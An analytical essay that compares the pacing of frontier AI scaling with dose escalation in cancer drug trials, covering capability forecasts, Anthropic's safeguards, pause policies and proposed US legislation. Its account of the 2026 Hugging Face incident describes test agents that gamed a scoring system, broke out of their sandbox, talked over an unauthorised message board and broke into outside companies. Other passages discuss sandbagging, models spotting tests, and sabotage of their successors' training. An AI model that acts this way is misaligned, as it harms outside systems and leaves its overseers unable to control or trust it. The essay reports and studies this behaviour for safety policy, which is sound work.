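Time horizons have grown steadily enough to support forecasts, although the pace has changed. METR's early estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities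 are improving rapidly* that abilities were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

One forecast gives an idea of how accurate such predictions can be. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The tasks that METR added in November make it harder to compare later results with her forecast.

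The individual measurements are much less precise than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than 12-fold range that equals about 13 months of progress at tenfold a year. METR (2026) explained that its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so few were hard enough to tell the best models apart. Two models could differ by several doublings in ability without the test reliably detecting it.

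Time horizons also describe a narrow kind of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautioned that progress in other abilities might not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement. Staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

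The gap may be even wider in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If Naam is right, benchmark trends overstate how much useful work a model can do unaided. They may still understate the danger, because an attacker does not need a reliable model. If a model succeeds at an attack only 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, provided the attacker loses little by failing. An attack could therefore be feasible even if the task is much longer than the model's 50% time horizon.

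A trend in software tasks cannot predict when AI systems will be able to do something specific, such as help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability depends on knowledge and laboratory work that software tasks do not measure. A forecast of general ability can help testers decide when to look for such an ability, but they still have to test for it directly.

AI models may also change the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (uncertainty interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. A threshold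 that looked 12 months away at the old pace would therefore arrive in about six months, with a range of four to nine.

Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, a more capable model may help its developer build the next one faster. That would be a difference from drug trials, where a higher dose does not make the next one arrive sooner.

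### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic acted on a warning about a model's abilities before any known harm. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it was unsure whether the model had reached the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required them whenever there was such doubt. Its earlier models had all needed only the baseline protections.

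Anthropic had warning one model before it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them but that models in the near future might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began to prepare because it saw a growing risk that its next releases would meet the threshold. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had still not determined whether the model needed the protections, but it applied them anyway. It had ruled out the need for the next level of protections.

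The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers in real time and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this gives staff more time to notice a theft.

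Anthropic could reasonably act on weaker evidence than an accelerated drug trial requires, because a false alarm would do less harm. The classifiers used some extra computation and occasionally blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. In an accelerated trial, a false alarm can mean treating dozens of extra patients at doses too low to help them, which is why Simon and colleagues waited for a second moderate side effect.

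Even so, the case does not show how much warning AI developers can expect. In a drug trial, investigators eventually reach a dose that causes DLTs, so they can estimate the gap between moderate and severe toxicity. Anthropic did not determine at the time whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so nobody knows how much further scaling lay between the first sign and the danger. Anthropic responded to the warning by adding protections and releasing the model, rather than by taking a smaller step.

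### Early signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The company had meant to isolate most of them from the internet and from one another, but the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and traced it largely to agents trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

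The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the result. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and the board carried more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

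By the standards of a cancer trial, the break-in looks more like a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) than a moderate side effect. The agents gained extensive access to another company's systems and took a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI halted some of its research in response. The events of the previous two months, which OpenAI reconstructed afterwards, are better candidates for moderate side effects. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

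| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on a shared internal server | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through that server | A team noticed messages and internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach those who later led the response |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Received a security alert the next day but failed to prevent the break-in |
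| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests |
| 8-9 July | Rebuilt the message board, regained internet access and entered an application at another company, Modal | No known response |
| 10-12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 13-19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated after an alert on 19 July and began to stop the tests |

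Milder harms came before more serious ones, roughly as an accelerated design requires. About six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the first intrusion at an outside company, which was long enough for a response. But the people handling the July outage did not know that agents had been communicating with one another, so they treated the outage as a security fault in one server.

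OpenAI also had tools that could have caught the problem. It already used other AI systems to monitor its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When investigators applied newer monitoring methods to old records, they found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. These warning signs were in the records before the tests began, but nobody had looked for them in this way.

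The sequence fits the drug comparison less well in one respect, because no large increase in scale separated the minor violations from the serious ones. The model behind most of the attack was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the early signs appeared while OpenAI was training it and related research models. This pattern resembles toxicity that builds up over repeated courses at the same dose. A test scheduled for the next doubling of effective compute would have come too late.

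AI developers also lack an agreed scale for such events. A nurse in a cancer trial can look up whether a patient's anaemia is grade 2 or grade 3, and the protocol specifies what to do next. OpenAI's staff had no comparable rule for a note on a shared server. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Without such records, nobody can estimate how often minor violations come before severe ones, the way Simon and colleagues did for side effects.

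### Which developers slowed down

OpenAI slowed its scaling in August 2026, partly because of the break-in and partly because Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both reasons and describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff trained and tested models at a smaller scale. It also kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules.

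Holding back the largest run in favour of smaller ones is the closest an AI developer has publicly come to switching from double steps to single ones. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Astra alone might have caused much of the delay, because OpenAI's framework already called for a halt at the Critical threshold.

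The company also made early signs easier to notice. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models.

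A second incident in September suggests that these changes affected how OpenAI responded. An internal research model briefly exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI had not ordered a comparable halt after a similar violation in May. Even with the new arrangements, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October.

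Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That assurance is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a day earlier. The leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

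### When a clean test result can mislead

A developer may see no warning because its tests are too small. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board. There would be about a 90% chance of seeing no such behaviour in 100 test runs. If the developer then ran 1,200 agents, there would be a 70% chance that at least one started a board, and the others could join it. One patient without side effects is weak evidence for the same reason, although side effects do not usually spread from one patient to another.

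The result also depends heavily on the test conditions. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. A clean result under those conditions would be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in an internal test with fewer protections.

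Experience with earlier models may not carry over either. OpenAI describes a new model that often looked for ways around the limits of its sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which it worked. Previous models would stop at those limits and return to the user. The new model's persistence helped it with long tasks but also made it more likely to find a security flaw.

Testers can also fail to bring out abilities that a model already has. The agents mainly responsible for the July break-in used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. They also shared discoveries across tests that were supposed to be separate, which OpenAI says made them far more capable than any individual agent. A test of one agent with a modest computing budget would have underestimated what 1,200 could do together. Such a test would be like giving a drug alone at a low dose when patients will take it at a high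 dose with other medicines.

Researchers have also found that models can sometimes conceal their abilities or misconduct from testers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an automated review of the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The same review detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Such evidence makes a low score more credible, but METR expected extending the approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

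Even an accurate test at the end of training does not establish a permanent upper limit on a model's abilities, because the model can later gain better tools, more reasoning time or help from other agents. In July, agents left instructions and stolen credentials on the message board, so later agents could begin where earlier ones had stopped. Their collective ability grew within days, without requiring any change to the model's weights.

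Finally, a warning sign can become rarer as models become more capable. Suppose a model breaks the rules of its sandbox in 40% of test scenarios, while its more capable successor does so in 3%. Testers would need six scenarios to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation from the older model, and 99 scenarios for the newer one.

In an accelerated trial, the absence of moderate side effects is evidence that the dose is still well below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), but only because toxicity rises with dose and the drug itself doesn't change between doses. AI models do change, because companies train them to avoid misconduct that developers have already seen. A lower rate of violations can therefore be a real improvement in behaviour while the model's ability to cause harm continues to grow.

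Part of such a fall might also come from the newer model recognising the test, since models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. This does not prove that a model would behave worse outside the test, but it makes a 3% violation rate weaker evidence about real use than the same rate from a model that could not recognise the test.

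## Could AI scaling take large steps at first and small ones near warning signs?

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to do smaller training runs before its largest planned one, but only after the trouble had started. In an accelerated drug trial, investigators write down beforehand what will make them slow down, and by how much. An AI developer could do the same. The rule below illustrates this by combining design 4 with parts of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Its numbers are examples rather than recommendations.

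### An illustrative rule

1. Start from a model that has passed a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. Measure every step in effective compute, relative to that model.
2. In the early phase, train to four times the last tested level, stop, and run a light check made up of short automated tests. Training resumes only when the results are in.
3. Count as a moderate event any sign on a list that staff wrote before training began. A model might complete one stage of a dangerous task unaided, or break a limit of its test environment without harming anyone. A severe event is completing the whole task, or harm outside the company.
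4. End the early phase at the first moderate or severe event in any model still in use, old or new. End it at a preset scale even if nothing has happened.
5. From then on, take steps of 2x, with a full check after each.
6. After a severe event, train nothing larger until the matching safeguards are working.

The full check takes the place of the larger cohort. Several independent teams test the model, using different tools and many agents at once, and then a small group of vetted users works with it for some weeks before the next step. Anthropic had versions of both ideas in 2023. Staff could begin with a simple multiple-choice test and run the thorough one only if the model did well, and the company could give a model with hazardous biological skills to a few vetted researchers, for example for work on cancer. The idea of ending the early phase at a preset point comes from the CC-3 antibody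 trial. In AI scaling, one moderate event is also enough to end that phase, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

The list of moderate events would be the hardest part to write. In September 2023, Anthropic judged that Claude 2 and similar models sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, though too unreliably to add much risk. If that counts, the early phase ended in 2023. But another 20 months passed before Anthropic released a model for which it could not rule out the weapons threshold. Effective compute would have grown about 60-fold in that time at the average pace Anthropic had estimated for the industry, not counting enhancements after training. A sign that comes so early is closer to a grade 1 side effect. The Hugging Face break-in came too late to serve as a warning. The useful signs fall somewhere between these two, and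 developers have no record of past cases from which to pick them.

### A thousandfold scale-up

Suppose a developer plans to scale up 1,024-fold, which is ten doublings.

| Schedule | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| 1.4x throughout | 21 |
| 2x throughout | 10 |
| Three steps of 4x, then 1.4x | 12 |
| Three steps of 4x, then four of 2x | 7 |
| 4x throughout | 5 |

Three steps of 4x bring the model to 64 times its starting level, and four doublings cover the remaining 16-fold. This takes three fewer checks than doubling throughout, but it is safe only if the danger lies in the range covered by the doublings. If the capability threshold is instead at 15x, with warning signs from 5x onwards, a developer that doubles finds the signs at 8x, about halfway to the threshold. A developer taking 4x steps sees a clean result at 4x and next tests at 16x, when the model has already passed the threshold.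 The rule for switching to smaller steps never operates, because no check falls between 5x and 15x.

The time the schedule saves depends on the tests as well as the steps. Say a light check takes one week, a full check takes six, and training waits for the results.

| Schedule | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|
| 2x throughout, every check full | 60 |
| 4x then 2x, every check full | 42 |
| 2x throughout, light checks up to 64x | 30 |
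| 4x then 2x, light checks up to 64x | 27 |

Light checks alone save 30 weeks. Adding larger steps saves only three more weeks and brings all the added risk of jumping past a threshold. Similarly, in Simon and colleagues' simulations, most of the saving in patients came from single-patient cohorts, while double steps added more of the harm. On these figures, a developer should keep doubling and shorten the early tests. If a light check took three weeks instead of one, larger steps would save nine weeks, and the choice would be closer. Light checks also miss more, so someone would have to run full checks on a few early models and compare the results.

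### The case for moving quickly at first

The argument for large early steps is that developers learn little from checks far below the danger, and those checks take up people who are needed later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have put the extra time to use. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks developers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause but wants to slow down for what he calls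 the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

This is partly hindsight. In September 2023, his own company, Anthropic, wrote that it did not know how much more scaling would create a significant risk of catastrophe, and that the next generation of models might be enough. Large steps from that point turned out well, but Anthropic could not have known that in advance.

By the rule above, the leading developers are past the early phase. OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company, which is clearly a severe event, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Large steps remain open mainly to a developer well behind the leaders, whose next 64-fold step stays within the range that others have already tested. Even then, others' results don't guarantee safety, as BIA 10-2474 seriously harmed trial volunteers although its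 drug class had a clean record.

### Unknown distance and harm to outsiders

Developers have no counterpart to the animal tests that investigators use to set a first dose. Anthropic compared its safety levels with the biosafety levels for laboratories, but acknowledged that its higher levels covered systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover germs that exist. Smaller models and rivals' models are a partial substitute, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to forecast each model's capabilities before training it. Animal tests have a long record, and their bad failures in London and Rennes were exceptions, though a supporter of the rule could cite them to argue that drug trials also start from unreliable evidence. No such record exists for a model larger than any before it, which favours ending the early phase at a low preset point or having no early phase at all.

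A patient in a phase I trial has agreed to the risk and is the one harmed if the dose is too high. Giving each dose to only one patient therefore limits the harm from a bad step. The harm from AI agents has no such limit when they can reach other people's computers. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast and the timing may be wrong, but the July agents did enter two outside companies' systems from what was meant to be a test.

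The reply is to contain the model by testing it in isolation and then releasing it to a few vetted users. This helps against misuse by customers, but less so if the containment itself fails. An ethics committee might accept a chance of overshoot for one consenting volunteer, but that chance is much harder to defend when strangers bear it.

### Copies are not patients

Three patients differ from one another, but a thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand examinations of one patient. In Simon and colleagues' terms, more runs reduce the uncertainty from chance variation within a patient (ε) but give no information about differences between patients (β). For a model, the counterpart to those differences is how people set it up: the tools they attach, the further training they give it, and the number of copies they run together. The full check above therefore varies testers and conditions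 instead of just adding runs.

AI testers have an advantage over drug testers because a dangerous ability found in one copy of a model is present in every copy, whereas a patient's reaction may be unique to that patient. But clean test results are less reassuring when a model will be heavily used. Finding no violations in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%, which would mean up to 3,000 violations a day if customers and staff start a million runs daily. The copies may also learn from one another, as they did in July.

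### Gains and harms that a step limit misses

A limit on training steps misses gains from better tools, which effective compute measures poorly. Anthropic's first policy dealt with part of this problem by counting a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with further work costing less than 1% of its original training. The illustrative rule could go further and require a separate check after a large increase in reasoning time or in the number of agents working together. This can work inside one company, but it fails for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can add the tools.

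Some dangers come to light only after release. Under the 2023 policy, if a model in use turned out to be more capable than its tests had indicated, Anthropic would also stop supplying it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones. Design 4 treats late side effects in much the same way. Both approaches work only if someone notices the problem. In its current policy, Anthropic addresses sabotage that would permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe, and notes that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that went unnoticed. An AI system inside a developer might influence how staff train its successors, or alter the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe. Neither smaller steps nor a longer trial with vetted users would reveal this.

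Anthropic's answer is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have other AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. If model weights were stolen, an investigator could at least find the moment of the theft in a log. But taking smaller scaling steps afterward would not bring the weights back, so, as with fialuridine, the limit has to come before the harm.

### When AI shortens the time between steps

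The comparison with drug trials is weakest on time, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* cites an open-ended AI safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with five to seven days each. The article adds that we can't tell from such results when AI research will be fully automated. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and two people are a small sample, but METR's estimate of a doubled pace also suggests that the work is speeding up.

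In Anthropic's illustration, effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, and doubling the rate makes it 81-fold. A 2x step then takes 1.9 months instead of 3.8. The six-week check in the example above would lengthen a step by about a third at the old pace and by nearly three quarters at the new one. Waiting for results therefore slows scaling by a larger proportion at a time when there is more to find.

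The natural reply is to set a minimum time for each step, as drug trials have always done. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

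Fourteen days is shorter than the single course that cancer investigators usually observe. A wait also limits growth only if something limits the size of each step. If each step doubles effective compute and work on the next model can't begin until the wait ends, a 90-day wait would limit growth to about 17-fold a year. A 60-day wait would allow about 68-fold, which is above the 35-fold that Anthropic estimated for recent years, and a 14-day wait would allow growth in the tens of millions, which is effectively no limit. With 4x steps, even a 90-day wait would allow nearly 280-fold growth a year. The voluntary wait gives Anthropic's staff time to look at a model, but it doesn't effectively limit how fast compute grows.

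### Competition between developers

Drug companies also race one another, but a regulator holds them all to similar rules, so none gains by skipping a dose review. AI developers have mostly set their own rules. Anthropic's 2026 policy was motivated by the possibility that one developer pauses while less careful rivals carry on. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

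The policy replaces the old promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors. They concern highly capable models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will end the delay if it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their standard or wait until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. The most likely situation is a close race among companies with uneven safeguards, which falls between the two cases, and the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing then.

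The argument is stronger against a pause than against step limits. At ninefold growth a year, a 1,024-fold scale-up takes a little over three years. The 27 weeks of testing in the example would add about a sixth to that time. This delay is a real sacrifice for a company whose lead is a few months, but it is split into periods of one to six weeks, and the company keeps releasing models in between.

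Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the competitive reasoning is partly self-defeating. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will lead others to match its standard, and he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own standard is still far too low, as he believes it is.

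International competition is harder to remove through regulation. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits in America alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less that was worth stealing. This would reduce China's gain but not remove it, since Chinese labs also do their own research.

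### Putting a step limit into law

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, comes closer than any other US bill to a legal step limit. It is still a discussion draft, from two House Democrats and one House Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could also apply to inputs, such as computing power, and CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight. Like the European guideline on drug trials, the draft sets no universal maximum, but a company would have to commit to a figure that an official could examine.

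The draft would also place government testers inside AI companies, including before the companies use a model internally. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties, emergency power to stop a dangerous model, and freedom for states to go further. Two rival bills contain no comparable limit on growth, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal standards.

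Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost at once. If effective scale grew ninefold a year, it would increase 27-fold in that time. At the doubled pace it would increase 729-fold, so a developer could complete most of the thousandfold scale-up in the example before the first legal limit applied.

Anthropic's part in this has been uneven. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back from existing law. Anthropic then promised changes (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). By the end of November, Amodei was calling for legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself.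 He had also warned that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support.

Any legal bound needs a measurement that a court would accept. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how to implement it, though he expects governments to try it. A supporter quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* had "no idea" how to measure the speed limit. Effective compute would be easy to dispute because it depends on the tasks a developer chooses.

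### Ceilings, smaller steps and no limits

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to build more capable models and moving the excess to serving customers and safety research. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Auditors can count chips and hours more easily than they can measure capability. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, which they think is probably too little. The cap would slow progress without limiting the size of any single step, because a fixed share of a growing stock of chips still grows and better training methods get more out of each chip.

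Others oppose further steps of any size for now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years. If talks fail and China is determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. In drug-trial terms, he thinks the next dose may already be too high and that no switch rule can be trusted to show it. Leicht objects that development would resume from a worse position after a pause.

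Taking small steps throughout is a compromise between Lifland's pause and the accelerated rule. It doesn't require guessing where the danger begins, and in the example it adds only three light checks. It doesn't help with harms that leave no trace, and someone would still have to enforce it. Scientific American reports that Anthropic also thinks a slowdown would need a credible way to show that companies had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

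Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, opposes any slowing of AI's self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible, partly to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. For those who want a slowdown, he offers a simpler rule: the company with the best model must not use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. Howard says this would stop the frontier by definition, but the second-placed company could use the best model to build a better one, and the ban would then pass to that company while the former leader caught up. His point about power is harder to answer, because a step limit that binds only willing companies leaves the largest steps to the others, and one that a government enforces gives that government a say over who may build the most capable systems.
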